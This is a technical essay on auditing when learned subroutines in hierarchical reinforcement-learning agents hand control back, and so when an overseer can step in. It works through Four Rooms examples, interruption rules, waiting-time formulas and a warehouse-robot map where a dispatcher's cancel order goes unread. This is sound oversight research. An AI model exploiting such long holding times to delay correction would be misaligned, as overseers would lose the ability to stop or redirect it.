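# Auditing when learned subroutines hand control back in hierarchical agents

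## How a hierarchical agent passes control between levels

Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods train agents to make decisions on more than one timescale. An upper level chooses a broad course of action, such as walking to the stairs. A learned sub-policy then picks the individual movements, often for many steps, before the upper level chooses again. A subroutine, technically called an option, consists of this sub-policy, a rule for where it may start, and a rule for when it stops. A hand-back is the moment when a subroutine stops and control returns to the level above.

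An overseer is a person or separate system entitled to stop or redirect the agent. In some designs, the overseer's corrections can take effect only when a subroutine hands control back. If training shapes the rule for when a subroutine stops, it also helps determine how often the overseer can intervene in these designs.

### States, rewards and options

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation as a state. At each primitive step, the smallest unit of time, the agent observes its state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that should collect as much reward as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying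 them once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state on.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest change to this picture that would let it include longer courses of action. Their answer was the option, a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

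- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the subroutine may start.
- π, the internal policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the subroutine runs.
- β, the termination function, gives for each state the probability that the subroutine stops on arriving there.

One of their examples is a subroutine for opening a door. Its internal policy controls reaching for, grasping and turning the knob. Its termination function ends the subroutine when the door is open, and its initiation set includes only states with a door. An ordinary action also fits the definition, as an option with β = 1 everywhere, which lasts one step. At the other extreme, an option with β = 0 everywhere runs until the episode ends. So the definition alone puts no useful limit on holding time, the number of primitive steps between a subroutine's start and its hand-back.

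A rule that depends only on the current state cannot implement a timeout, because the state does not show how long the subroutine has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore allowed a wider class, semi-Markov options, whose policies and stopping rules may depend on everything that has happened since the subroutine started. A learned β is often a neural-network output that a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists deterministic rules, thresholds, event triggers and learned distributions over durations. An auditor may therefore find no termination network in the code even though the agent has a stopping rule.

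### One episode in the Four Rooms

The most common way to run a hierarchical agent is call-and-return. The upper level (formally the "policy over options") picks a subroutine, the subroutine chooses every action until its termination condition β stops it, and the upper level picks again.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated their framework with a small grid world that later researchers have kept using. Walls divide the grid into four rooms, connected in a ring by four one-cell doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move goes in the intended direction two times in three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Each room has two hand-written subroutines, one leading to each of its doorways, for a total of eight. A subroutine can start anywhere in its room or in the doorway it doesn't lead to. Its β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere else, including the doorways.

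Suppose the agent starts in the upper-left corner and the goal is the right-hand doorway. On the usual 13-by-13 map, if no move slips, the episode goes like this:

| Primitive step | Position | β | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Upper-left corner | – | Upper level: picks the subroutine for the top doorway |
| 1–6 | Inside the upper-left room | 0 | The running subroutine picks each move |
| 7 | Top doorway | 1 | Hand-back. Upper level: picks the subroutine for the right-hand doorway |
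| 8–13 | Inside the upper-right room | 0 | The running subroutine picks each move |
| 14 | Right-hand doorway (the goal) | 1 | Hand-back |

The upper level chooses again at step 14 because the agent receives the goal cell's reward of 1 on its next move. Any move earns that reward, so the choice makes no difference. The upper level therefore makes two decisions that matter in fourteen steps, while an agent choosing single actions would make fourteen. An overseer who could act only at hand-backs would have one opportunity to intervene between the start and the goal, at step 7.

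In this grid, a subroutine returns control based on where the agent is, whether or not the subroutine has succeeded. Slips can change when control returns, but not this rule. An agent that slips sideways in the middle of a room is still in the room, where β is 0, so the same subroutine continues and takes longer. An agent that slips into the wrong doorway triggers a hand-back even though the subroutine has failed.

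### The value of carrying on

Two quantities describe what a subroutine is worth. Q(s, o) is the discounted reward to expect if the agent follows subroutine o from state s until it stops, and the upper level then chooses as usual. V(s) is the discounted reward to expect if the upper level chooses afresh in s. It is an average of the Q values of the available subroutines, each weighted by the probability that the upper level picks it. The difference is the option advantage:

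A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

When A is negative, the agent would do better, by its own estimates, to choose again than to carry on.

Q, V and the advantage are easy to calculate on the grid if we ignore slips and set γ to 0.9, the value Sutton and colleagues used. From the corner, the route through the top doorway takes 14 steps, so its Q is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. The route through the left doorway goes round three rooms and takes 20 steps, so its Q is about 0.12. If the upper level always picks the better route, the corner's V is about 0.23. The advantage is then 0 for the top-doorway subroutine and about −0.11 for the left-doorway subroutine.

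The upper level may still pick the left doorway during learning, because in the 1999 experiments it chose at random with probability 0.1 to explore. Four moves later, the agent can be two cells short of that doorway. Carrying on would then take 16 more steps to reach the goal, while turning back for the top doorway would take 12, and the advantage is still about −0.10. Under call-and-return, the agent nevertheless walks on to the left doorway and gets its next decision there at step 6, with 14 steps still to go, as many as when it started. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this limitation "commitment". One remedy is interruption, which stops a subroutine before its own stopping rule would end it.

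Designers accept commitment because choosing among subroutines can take a lot of computation, especially if it involves planning or a large network. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a longer run spreads the computation for one choice over more steps. Longer runs also leave more time between the moments at which anyone could redirect the agent.

### Decisions at irregular times

In an ordinary Markov decision process a decision falls on every tick of the clock. For the upper level the gap between decisions varies. It was seven steps in the example, slips would have made it longer, and nobody knows the exact figure in advance. The theory for this case is that of the semi-Markov decision process, in which each choice leads to a next state and also to a random amount of elapsed time. If the chosen subroutine runs for k steps, the value of the state where it started is the expectation of

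r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way and s′ is the state at hand-back. The factor γᵏ is where duration enters: a subroutine that reaches the same place later is worth less. Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process with any fixed set of options, each of which runs to termination, forms a semi-Markov decision process at the upper level. Standard planning and learning methods therefore carry over. The condition about running to termination is essential, and an overseer who cuts subroutines short is operating outside it.

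The simplest learning methods at the upper level treat a subroutine as an indivisible unit. They record only the state where it started, which subroutine it was, the reward it collected, the state where it ended and how long it took. The sources don't discuss what this means for an auditor, but a log of these records would have two useful rows for the fourteen-step episode above and nothing about what happened between each subroutine's start and end.

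The agent is also harder to predict from outside. Viewed one primitive step at a time, its behaviour is usually not Markov, because its next action depends on which subroutine is running as well as on the state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and putting one down, which can call for different actions in the same intermediate state. An observer who records states and actions but not the active subroutine will sometimes see the agent act differently in the same state, and will have no way to tell why.

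### What brings control back

The doorway rule was written by hand. Much of the later research tries to learn subroutines from data, and the methods differ on when a subroutine should stop.

Option-critic methods learn the stopping rule from reward. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained the internal policies, the termination functions and the upper level together, without subgoals or extra rewards. Training makes an option more likely to stop where its advantage is negative and less likely where it is positive. In the Four Rooms grid, with the goal in the right-hand doorway and a random starting cell, agents with four or eight options became more likely to stop near doorways, without being told that doorways were special. The result is encouraging, but the grid is tiny and doorways are its only obvious landmark. A hand-written rule specifies exactly where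 control will return, whereas a learned termination function β gives only a probability for each cell, which can keep changing as long as training continues.

Feudal hierarchies, in which a "manager" sets goals for a "worker", usually limit how long the worker runs. Klissarov and colleagues describe the worker's run as ending when it reaches the goal or after a fixed number of steps. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which brought feudal hierarchies to deep networks, gives the manager a fixed horizon of c steps. Konidaris and Barto introduced skill chaining in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*. This method builds a sequence of subroutines that leads to a final reward, with each subroutine stopping where the next can start.

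If an overseer can act only when a subroutine hands back control, an audit needs to establish what determines when that happens. Depending on the design, it may be a reward signal, a number in a configuration file, or the learned starting conditions of another subroutine, and each needs different checks.

Some current systems put their safeguards at hand-backs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that estimates, for each available subroutine, the probability that its entire run will be safe. The filter then makes the upper level less likely to choose the risky ones. The chosen subroutine keeps control until its own termination condition holds. In a simulated city with pedestrians and a forbidden zone, a filter trained in advance kept violations near zero on the larger of two maps. A filter trained while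 the agent was running cut violations by 87% compared with the same kind of agent without a filter.

Those subroutines had fixed, hand-written stopping rules. Each one drove in a compass direction and stopped at the next intersection. I expect the method to be sensitive to these rules.

The estimate multiplies the safety probabilities of all the steps in a run. If each step were 99% safe, a seven-step run would be safe with probability 0.93 and a seventy-step run with probability 0.49. A stopping rule that gradually produced longer runs would therefore change the quantity the filter had learned to estimate. Ascari and colleagues leave learned subroutines to future work, and their convergence proof assumes that every subroutine ends within some fixed number of steps.

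Other designs give people a separate way to take control. In the robot-learning system *UniIntervene++* (2026), an automated supervisor reassigns control only when the current option ends, but a human can use an external override to end whatever is running. The time between hand-backs therefore limits when the automated supervisor can act, but not when the human can. An auditor needs to know which arrangement a system uses before using holding times to assess oversight.

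Most of the research behind these methods had aims other than oversight. Klissarov and colleagues describe the benefits of hierarchy mainly as better exploration, easier assignment of credit for results, transfer between tasks and more efficient planning. In a short passage on interpretability, they suggest that people could follow an agent's reasoning at the level of subroutines and give corrective feedback, but they don't discuss when a correction would take effect. Bacon and colleagues judged their Four Rooms agents by how fast they learned and how fast they recovered when the goal moved. The findings about when subroutines stop therefore concern learning and performance, and their bearing on oversight is largely inferred.

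No standard procedure exists for auditing hand-backs, but the research supports a workable order:

1. Find every point at which something can stop a running subroutine: its own rule, the upper level or the overseer.
2. Measure holding times and set a limit on them.
3. Work out from the training objective whether a learned stopping rule will drift towards stopping after every step.
4. Look for penalties and objectives that push the other way and keep subroutines running.
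5. Where a timer or a success signal returns control, examine the timer or the signal.
6. Check where each subroutine may start and what can follow it.
7. Force a stop, and record what it does to the agent's behaviour and to its later learning.

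## Finding where a running subroutine can be stopped

The first step of the audit is to list everything that can take control from a running subroutine. The list is easy to get wrong because a single line of code often triggers several events. In a typical call-and-return program, the agent evaluates the termination condition β after each primitive step. When the subroutine stops, the program also stops adding up the subroutine's rewards, lets the upper level choose again and, in some systems, reads any instructions that an overseer has sent in the meantime. A designer could time each of these events separately.

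### Ending a task and returning control

The door-opening subroutine's task ends when the door is open. In training, rewards count for the subroutine up to that point, so where the task ends affects what the subroutine learns to do. The end of the task doesn't have to determine when the upper level can change course. The upper level could reconsider at every step while the door is still half closed, and a person with a stop button could halt the robot at any time.

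Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use two functions where most hierarchical agents use one. The termination function β sets the boundary of the task, so changing it can change the problem the subroutine has to learn. The decision interruption function β̂ gives the probability in each state that control returns to a higher level. Changing it affects only when another level can take over.

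Under call-and-return, β̂ equals β, so the upper level chooses only when a task ends. At the other extreme, β̂ is 1 in every state and the upper level chooses at every primitive step. Liu and Jing call these two modes semi-Markov execution and Markov execution. The door-opening task has the same rewards and end point in both modes.

An outside override is separate from both functions. Suppose a subroutine usually runs for 500 steps, and at step 100 an overseer decides that it should stop:

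| How the overseer's order takes effect | Wait |
|---|---|
| The upper level reads it, and chooses only when the task ends | 400 steps |
| The upper level reads it, and chooses at every step | 1 step |
| A separate override halts the subroutine directly | 1 step |

The task is equally long in all three cases, but its length matters to the overseer only in the top row, where the order has to wait until control returns at the end of the task. This is an inference from Liu and Jing's distinction, since they study reward and don't discuss overseers. In UniIntervene++, the robot-learning system described earlier, the top row applies to the automated supervisor and the bottom row to the human operator.

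An auditor can find the return rule in code by looking for every place where the program changes its record of the active subroutine, then tracing the conditions that lead there. The search should include timeouts, error handlers and environment resets. In the framework of Sutton and colleagues, for example, the end of an episode also ends the running option.

### How often the upper level can choose again

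Many designs lie between the two extremes. Klissarov and colleagues describe them with a single number, the check interval k. Every k primitive steps, the agent considers whether to replace the running subroutine. It does so at every step when k = 1, and the design becomes call-and-return when k is as long as the subroutine's whole run.

The Four Rooms example shows the effect of k. There, the agent had picked the left doorway by chance, although the route through the top doorway was six steps shorter. If it switches at the first check that favours the better route, and no move slips, its total journey is:

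| Check interval | Where the agent changes course | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | After one move | 14 |
| k = 4 | Two cells short of the left doorway | 16 |
| k = 5 | One cell short of the left doorway | 18 |
| Call-and-return | No earlier than the left doorway | 20 |

With k = 1, the mistake does not delay the agent, because the first move towards the left doorway also brings it closer to the top one.

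A longer interval k between checks saves computation, as longer runs do, but an overseer whose orders take effect only at checks may have to wait as long as k. If k is fixed in a configuration file, that limit holds however training changes β.

When k is above 1, the state and the active subroutine are not enough to predict what the agent will do next, because that also depends on how many steps remain until the next check. Klissarov and colleagues point out that adding a counter to the state solves this. The audit log should include the counter too. Otherwise, the log may show the agent switching subroutines in one run and continuing the same one in another, even though the logged state and active subroutine are identical.

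### Switching when another choice looks better

At each check, the agent needs some way to decide whether to switch. Sutton and colleagues proposed to interrupt subroutine o in state s whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

or, in other words, whenever the option advantage is negative. They proved that an agent that adds this rule to a fixed set of options never does worse, from any starting state, than the same agent under call-and-return. If it has any chance of reaching a state where the rule applies, it does strictly better.

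The proof compares two agents that start in the same state with the same upper level. One always runs its subroutines to the end. The other may interrupt its first subroutine, but runs all later ones to the end. They behave identically until the interruption rule applies in some state s′. From there, the expected reward is Q(s′, o) for the agent that continues subroutine o and V(s′) for the agent that chooses again. The rule applies only where V(s′) is larger, so the interruption cannot lower the expected reward. Repeating the argument without end for each later subroutine gives an agent that can interrupt every subroutine, and the value does not fall at any step.

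Sutton and colleagues illustrated the gain with a navigation task on a continuous plane. The agent moves 0.01 units at a time, in any direction, and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Each of its seven hand-written controllers heads straight for one landmark and works only within a circle around it. One landmark is the goal. If the agent runs every controller until it arrives at its landmark, the best route takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as that looks better, cutting corners and arriving in 474 steps. The best possible path takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 excess steps. It needs little extra computation because the agent has already computed Q to plan its route.

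The saving was larger in a task with momentum. The agent had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, using one controller that stopped at 1 and another that stopped at 2. Under call-and-return, the mass had to almost stop at 1 before continuing, and the trip took over 200 steps, compared with 121 with interruption.

The 1999 proof uses discounted rewards. In *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) extended it to agents that run indefinitely and try to maximize reward per step, which is closer to a system in continuous service. They tested the interruption rule in a version of Four Rooms where the agent had only subroutines for reaching doorways, but the goal was not in a doorway. With interruption, the agent could head for the lower doorway and stop on the way, most likely in the cell just above the goal. It earned reward at a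 higher rate than an agent that ran every subroutine to the end. No termination function marked that cell as a stopping place, so an auditor who mapped stopping points from the termination functions alone would have missed it.

Klissarov and colleagues stress that the guarantee requires the subroutines' policies and stopping rules to stay fixed. If the agent is still learning them, unrestricted interruption can lead it to end every subroutine after one step, a failure covered in a later section. The proof also assumes correct values, but a neural network's estimates contain errors, and an agent may abandon a good subroutine because of one.

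The agent also needs value estimates for states in the middle of a run. Wan and colleagues note that interruption works only with learning methods that update at every step inside an option. According to Liu and Jing, some goal-setting hierarchies with fixed-length runs estimate only the value of a complete run. To properly compare continuing with switching partway through, such an agent needs estimates that account for the elapsed time.

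### Whose values the check uses

Q and V are the agent's estimates of its own reward, so a check that compares them catches only mistakes that show up in those estimates.

In the original fourteen-step Four Rooms episode, the agent goes through the top doorway and then the upper-right room. This is the best route, so its advantage is 0 throughout. With k = 1, the agent would check at every step and never switch. Suppose someone is working in the upper-right room and the overseer wants the agent to stay out. If the reward doesn't reflect this, the agent will still carry on after every check. The agent may also interrupt a subroutine that the overseer wanted it to finish, such as backing slowly out of a narrow space, because a quicker choice has a higher value.

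Frequent checks are still useful to an overseer who can act on them, for example by removing a subroutine from the list of choices or ordering a different one. For each check on the map, an auditor should therefore record what information enters the decision and who can change it. If only the agent's values enter, the agent can correct itself at the check, but the overseer can't intervene.

### The price of choosing more often

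Liu and Jing offer the most direct evidence on whether frequent hand-backs would make the agent perform worse, an objection a developer might raise. They start with an example small enough to work out by hand.

An agent has to reach a goal by walking round a central obstacle, through either a left or a right corridor. Each step adds a penalty of 1. The upper level picks a target cell exactly five moves away, and the lower level walks towards it. A special cell at the start of each corridor moves the agent further along half the time, by two cells in the left corridor and eight in the right.

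On the left, the first target lies one cell past the special cell, so a jump carries the agent beyond it. Under call-and-return, the agent walks back to the target before continuing, and the journey takes 12 steps with or without the jump. If the upper level can choose at every step, it abandons the target after a jump and the agent arrives in 10 steps, for an average of 11.

An upper level trained to choose at every step finds a better route. It sends the agent to the right-hand corridor, where the agent steps on and off the special cell until it gets the long jump, and the journey takes 8 steps on average. Under call-and-return, the same upper level gives the worst result. It commits to a target four cells along the corridor, so an agent that has jumped to the far end has to walk back to reach it. The journey takes 14 steps with or without the jump.

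| | Run with call-and-return | Run with a fresh choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level trained for call-and-return | −12 | −11 |
| Upper level trained for a fresh choice at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the upper level choose more often after training is alone responsible for the change from −12 to −11. Retraining the upper level for that mode raises the return from −11 to −8. The −14 shows the risk of training an agent with frequent checks and removing them later to save computation. The agent would lose opportunities for correction and could also perform worse than one that had never had the checks.

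Liu and Jing proved that in a hierarchy with one upper level and one layer of subroutines, the four returns always come in this order, though some may be equal. The proof assumes that each upper level is optimal for the mode it was trained in. Moving from call-and-return to a fresh choice at every step then cannot reduce the expected return.

Deeper hierarchies must also meet a condition that Liu and Jing call compatibility, which requires every choice open to a lower level to be open to the top level too. The top level's best choice is then at least as good for the top level's task as anything a lower level was about to do. Without compatibility, a new decision has to pass down through middle levels that may have their own rewards. For example, a top level rewarded for speed might restart a middle level rewarded for saving battery, which might then replace a fast route already under way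 with a slow one.

Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which no task has ended, so call-and-return would let the lower level carry on. Starting again from the top instead leads down a different branch, which is worth less to the task the agent is trying to complete. More frequent hand-backs can therefore reduce performance in an agent with three or more levels.

They also ran experiments. In Four Rooms, they trained option-critic agents, which learn their stopping rules from reward, with either four or eight options. They varied how often a move went astray, and whether the agent then landed in a neighbouring cell or anywhere on the map. This gave twelve settings. In all twelve, the same trained agents needed fewer steps on average when the upper level chose at every step, with savings of between 6% and 28%. Agents that collected their training data under call-and-return, but learned values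 for choosing at every step, did better still. These are the average numbers of steps when one move in three could go astray:

| Options and type of disturbance | Call-and-return | Same agents, fresh choice at every step | Agents trained for a fresh choice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, neighbouring cell | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| 8, neighbouring cell | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| 4, anywhere | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
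| 8, anywhere | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Results varied a lot between training runs, especially with four options. The 41.8 in the top row has a standard deviation of 35.1, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than the size of any single saving.

The largest gain from changing only how a trained agent was executed came in a simulated navigation task, where a four-legged "ant" robot had to reach random positions on a map. Liu and Jing used HAC, a method in which the upper level sets subgoals for the lower level. After training, they added a disturbance in which the simulator had a 10% chance, every ten steps, of moving the robot to a random place. The success rate was 49.1% under call-and-return and 72.1% when the upper level could set a new subgoal at every step. In one call-and-return episode, the simulator moved the robot at step 10, and the robot made no progress until step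 23 because it was still pursuing a subgoal that made sense only from its old position.

Without the disturbance, the gains in three robot tasks were only two or three percentage points. Frequent choices seem to help most when something unexpected happens during a run. An overseer is also most likely to want to step in then, so the same design may often improve both performance and oversight, though nobody has tested this directly.

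However, agents that chose afresh at every step from the start of training did clearly worse than agents trained under call-and-return in the two Four Rooms settings for which Liu and Jing plot learning curves in their main comparison. Long runs of a single subroutine help an agent explore. They also give each subroutine complete examples to learn from, whereas constant switching leaves it with fragments in which another subroutine chose some of the actions. These benefits during training are no reason to keep long runs once training is over.

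For two-level agents with well-trained upper levels, this evidence suggests that frequent hand-backs at deployment reduce task performance little or not at all, and sometimes improve it. The tests were all in simulation, mostly in small environments. Liu and Jing also warn that switching modes may do harm in other algorithms, especially if the upper level is still far from optimal. A developer can check this with little effort by running the same trained agent in both modes and comparing the results.

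The results count steps, successes and reward, but not the extra computation needed to choose more often. They show that giving an overseer the opportunity to intervene can have little effect on the agent's performance, but they don't measure the effect of the interventions themselves. In every experiment, the agent switched in pursuit of its own reward. An overseer who stops it for a reason that the reward leaves out may well lower its score.

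### A map of a three-level agent

None of these sources provides a template for mapping stopping points, but the distinctions they draw are enough to build one. Suppose a warehouse robot has three levels. A planner picks jobs, such as bringing a box to the packing desk. The job picks skills, such as driving to a shelf or lifting a box. The skill controls the wheels and arm, taking ten primitive steps per second. A dispatcher in an office can send messages to the planner, and workers on the floor can press an emergency button.

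| What can intervene | When it can act | What it stops | Who chooses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's termination function | At any step, with a learned probability | The skill | The job |
| The job's check on the skill | Every 20 steps, if another skill has a higher value | The skill | The job |
| The job's termination function | At any step, with a learned probability | The job and its skill | The planner |
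| The planner's check on the job | Never, because the planner uses call-and-return | Nothing | – |
| The dispatcher's message | When the planner next chooses | Nothing that is already running | The planner |
| The emergency button | At the next step | All movement | The person who resets the robot |

The dispatcher's row shows that the dispatcher cannot cancel a running job by message, because the planner reads messages only when it chooses a job, and it chooses one only after the last has ended. If a job takes four minutes and the dispatcher sends a cancel message after thirty seconds, the job checks its skills about 105 more times before it ends, and the message is not read at any of these checks. A log of the robot's activity would show many decisions during that time, but the dispatcher could not have influenced any of them.

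For this reason, an auditor should count hand-backs separately for each level. Under Liu and Jing's rule, when stopping conditions at several levels apply in the same step, the highest one takes effect. Suppose that in some state the skill has a 0.2 probability of returning control and the job has a 0.01 probability. The planner then gets control with probability 0.01, and the job gets it with probability 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.198. The total probability of a hand-back is about 0.21, but fewer than one in twenty of these hand-backs reaches the planner, the level that can receive messages from the dispatcher.

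One remedy is to let the planner choose again every 20 steps, which would cut the dispatcher's longest wait to two seconds. Each job could keep its old end point, so its task wouldn't change. But this robot doesn't meet the compatibility condition, because the planner can choose only among jobs, while the levels below it choose among skills and movements. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that replanning this often would preserve performance.

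A narrower change avoids that risk. The planner could check for a cancellation every 20 steps and otherwise leave the current job and skill unchanged. The robot would then behave exactly as before unless the dispatcher intervened.

The auditor should test each row of the finished map by triggering the stop it describes in the middle of a run, then recording how many steps pass before another level takes control and which level that is. For the emergency button, the auditor should also check whether the program still records the old skill as active when someone resets the robot. If it does, the robot may resume what it was doing, in which case the button only pauses the skill.

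## Measuring how long control is held and setting a limit

A map of stopping points shows where a subroutine could hand back control, but the auditor has to run the agent to measure how often it does. The warehouse robot's skills have a learned probability of stopping at each step, so a skill might run for two steps or two thousand.

The agent should not be learning during the measurement, because its termination function β may change and a week's log would then mix several stopping rules. The auditor should freeze the policy, keep any random exploration at its deployment setting, and give the agent tasks like those it will meet in use.

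### What to log

For each run of a subroutine, the log needs the step and state where it started, the step and state where it handed back, what ended it, and what the upper level chose next. Here is an invented log of 100 steps, with the states left out:

| Subroutine | Start | Hand-back | Holding time | What ended it | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0 | 12 | 12 | Its termination function | Drive |
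| Drive | 12 | 40 | 28 | Its termination function | Drive |
| Drive | 40 | 45 | 5 | A check by the upper level | Lift |
| Lift | 45 | 75 | 30 | Its termination function | Drive |
| Drive | 75 | – | At least 25 | The log stopped | – |

There are four hand-backs but only two switches, at steps 45 and 75. Someone watching the robot would see one 45-step drive, although control returned to the upper level at steps 12 and 40, and an overseer who could act at hand-backs could have intervened then. The completed runs average about 19 steps from hand-back to hand-back but 37.5 from switch to switch, so measuring by switches makes the robot look half as easy to correct as it is.

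In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) drew an Atari agent's path and coloured it by active option. A long stretch of one colour could mean either that one option ran without stopping or that it stopped after every step and the upper level kept picking it again. They state that their stretches were unbroken runs, and they mark the terminations in a separate picture.

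The last row of the log may record a run that was still under way when the log stopped. Deleting such unfinished runs makes holding times look shorter, because a long run is more likely than a short one to be under way at that point. It can also hide single-subroutine dominance, the failure the auditor is looking for, in which one subroutine runs for nearly the whole task and the episode may always end before it hands back control. Methods from survival analysis, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, can make use of a run that lasted "at least 25 steps". Runs that an overseer cut short can be treated the same way.

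Logging β, the probability of stopping, at every step also helps, even when the subroutine keeps control. Without this log, two 30-step runs look identical in the table even if one had a 2% chance of stopping at each step and the other had no chance until the last.

### Inferring boundaries from behaviour

When the auditor has only a recording of states and actions, or the agent is a single network with no labelled subroutines, the auditor has to infer where each subroutine starts and ends.

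A common approach is to fit a model with two hidden variables at each step. Klissarov and colleagues describe these as a code for the active skill and a boundary signal, which is the counterpart of an option's termination. An encoder network infers codes and boundaries from the trajectory, and a decoder network reconstructs the agent's actions from the states and the inferred codes. Training improves the match between reconstructed and recorded actions, and penalizes codes and boundaries that are far from a prior, a distribution over them that the modeller usually fixes beforehand.

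Unfortunately, very different boundaries can reproduce the same actions. A single code for the whole trajectory can do it, and so can a new code at every step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, showed how badly this can go in a grid world where the agent picks up three objects in order, which puts the natural boundaries between one object and the next. They measured precision, the share of reported boundaries that were real, and recall, the share of real boundaries that the model found:

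| Training objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the actions | 0.19 | 0.99–1 |
| The same, with skills of at least three steps | 0.26–0.27 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a penalty on description length | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The models in the top row placed a boundary after every action. An auditor who trusted them would wrongly conclude that the agent handed back control at every step, which is the most reassuring result possible. The auditor could not detect this error from the fit, because all the models learned to reproduce the demonstrations.

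The penalty in the bottom row increases with the information needed to list a trajectory's skills, so it favours a few skills that recur often. It worked well on demonstrations made of repeated pick-ups. But it also favours longer segments, which is a problem when the auditor wants to measure segment length. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) assumes even more about the segments. Its prior pulls them towards a preset length, and the model was given the number of segments in each recording. On a simulated robot arm that touched a series of targets, its accuracy in recovering the exact boundaries was still only 62% with three targets and 42% with five. Accuracy rose above 98% when training included labels for either the targets or the boundaries.

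Access to an agent's internals can help measure how long a subroutine holds control. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the actions of agents moving between subgoals. They froze it, then trained a second network to steer its internal activations. This second network has a gate that opens when one steering signal replaces another. Without any labels, the gate learned to open almost exactly when the subgoal changed. When they trained the two networks together instead, the gate usually opened only once, at the start. An auditor would have read that as one subroutine in control throughout, although the difference came from how the gate was trained and not from the agents' behaviour.

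Current models are also unreliable at segmenting robot video. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In recordings with up to four actions, the models reported 1.48 to 1.70 times the true number of segments. In recordings with nine or more, they reported only 0.51 to 0.65 times, which would make the average segment look one and a half to two times as long as it was.

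Segmentation is much more accurate with labelled examples of the same kind of behaviour. In *DexStitch* (2026), a classifier trained on 216 labelled human demonstrations found 242 segments in 24 new demonstrations that actually contained 241. For software agents, accuracy seems to depend heavily on the type of system. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, for boundary detection on synthetic logs. Within one software stack, the detector scored 0.84 for single agents using tools and 0.13 for groups of agents under an orchestrator. Simple rules can also put boundaries in the wrong place. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) marks a boundary wherever two successive actions differ by more than a threshold, which can split one skill in two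 when the user goes from clicking to typing.

Even a perfect method of this kind would miss some hand-backs. If the upper level picks the same subroutine again and the behaviour doesn't change, the recording contains no trace of the decision. Wei and colleagues' labels start a new segment only when the main skill changes, so a model that matched them exactly would detect switches between skills rather than hand-backs. Inferred boundaries are good enough to flag suspiciously long stretches, provided the auditor has first tested the method on a similar agent whose hand-backs are known, but they are a poor basis for certifying that an agent meets a limit. If the developer can add a line of code to log each hand-back, the log is much better evidence.

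### Why the average misleads

Suppose every run of one agent's subroutines lasts exactly 10 steps. In a second agent, nine runs in ten last 1 step and one in ten lasts 91, so the average is also 10. If an overseer decides to intervene at a random step and has to wait for the next hand-back, the average wait, counting the current step, is 5.5 steps with the first agent and about 42 with the second.

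The gap arises because a random step is likely to fall in a long run. In ten typical runs, the second agent spends 9 steps on the short runs and 91 on the long one, so an overseer who arrives at a random step has a 91% chance of arriving during a long run.

The general formula takes three steps. Let D be the holding time and E the average over runs.

1. A run of length d occupies d steps. Runs of this length therefore make up a share d × P(D = d) / E[D] of all steps.
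2. The overseer is equally likely to arrive at any step of such a run. The number of steps left, counting the current one, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to d, and averages (d + 1)/2.
3. Multiplying the share by the average wait and adding up over all lengths gives

average wait = E[D(D + 1)] / (2E[D])

For the first agent, this is 10 × 11 / 20 = 5.5. For the second, it is (0.9 × 1 × 2 + 0.1 × 91 × 92) / 20 = 41.95. An auditor can put logged holding times into the formula. The formula applies when the overseer's timing is independent of the agent's. If trouble tends to start early in long runs, and the overseer reacts to trouble, the wait will be longer than the formula gives.

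A learned stopping rule can produce runs of very uneven length even when the stopping probability β is the same in every state. With β = 0.02, the probability that a subroutine is still running after n steps is 0.98ⁿ. The average run lasts 50 steps, but about 13% of runs (0.98¹⁰⁰) pass 100 steps, and those runs take up about 40% of the agent's time. At any point in a run, even after 200 steps, the average wait for a hand-back is still 50 steps, because the chance of stopping doesn't depend on how long the run has lasted.

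Published figures on options are often averages, which can be hard to convert into waiting times. Harb and colleagues plot the average termination probability during training. An average of 0.02 could mean 0.02 in every state, or 0.2 in a tenth of the states the agent visits and 0 in the rest, where a subroutine might never stop. They also give a formula for an option's expected discounted duration, 1/(1 − γκ), where κ is the probability of continuing. With κ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 34, although the average run lasts 50 steps. Discounting makes sense for the agent's objective, but an overseer has to wait the full number of steps.

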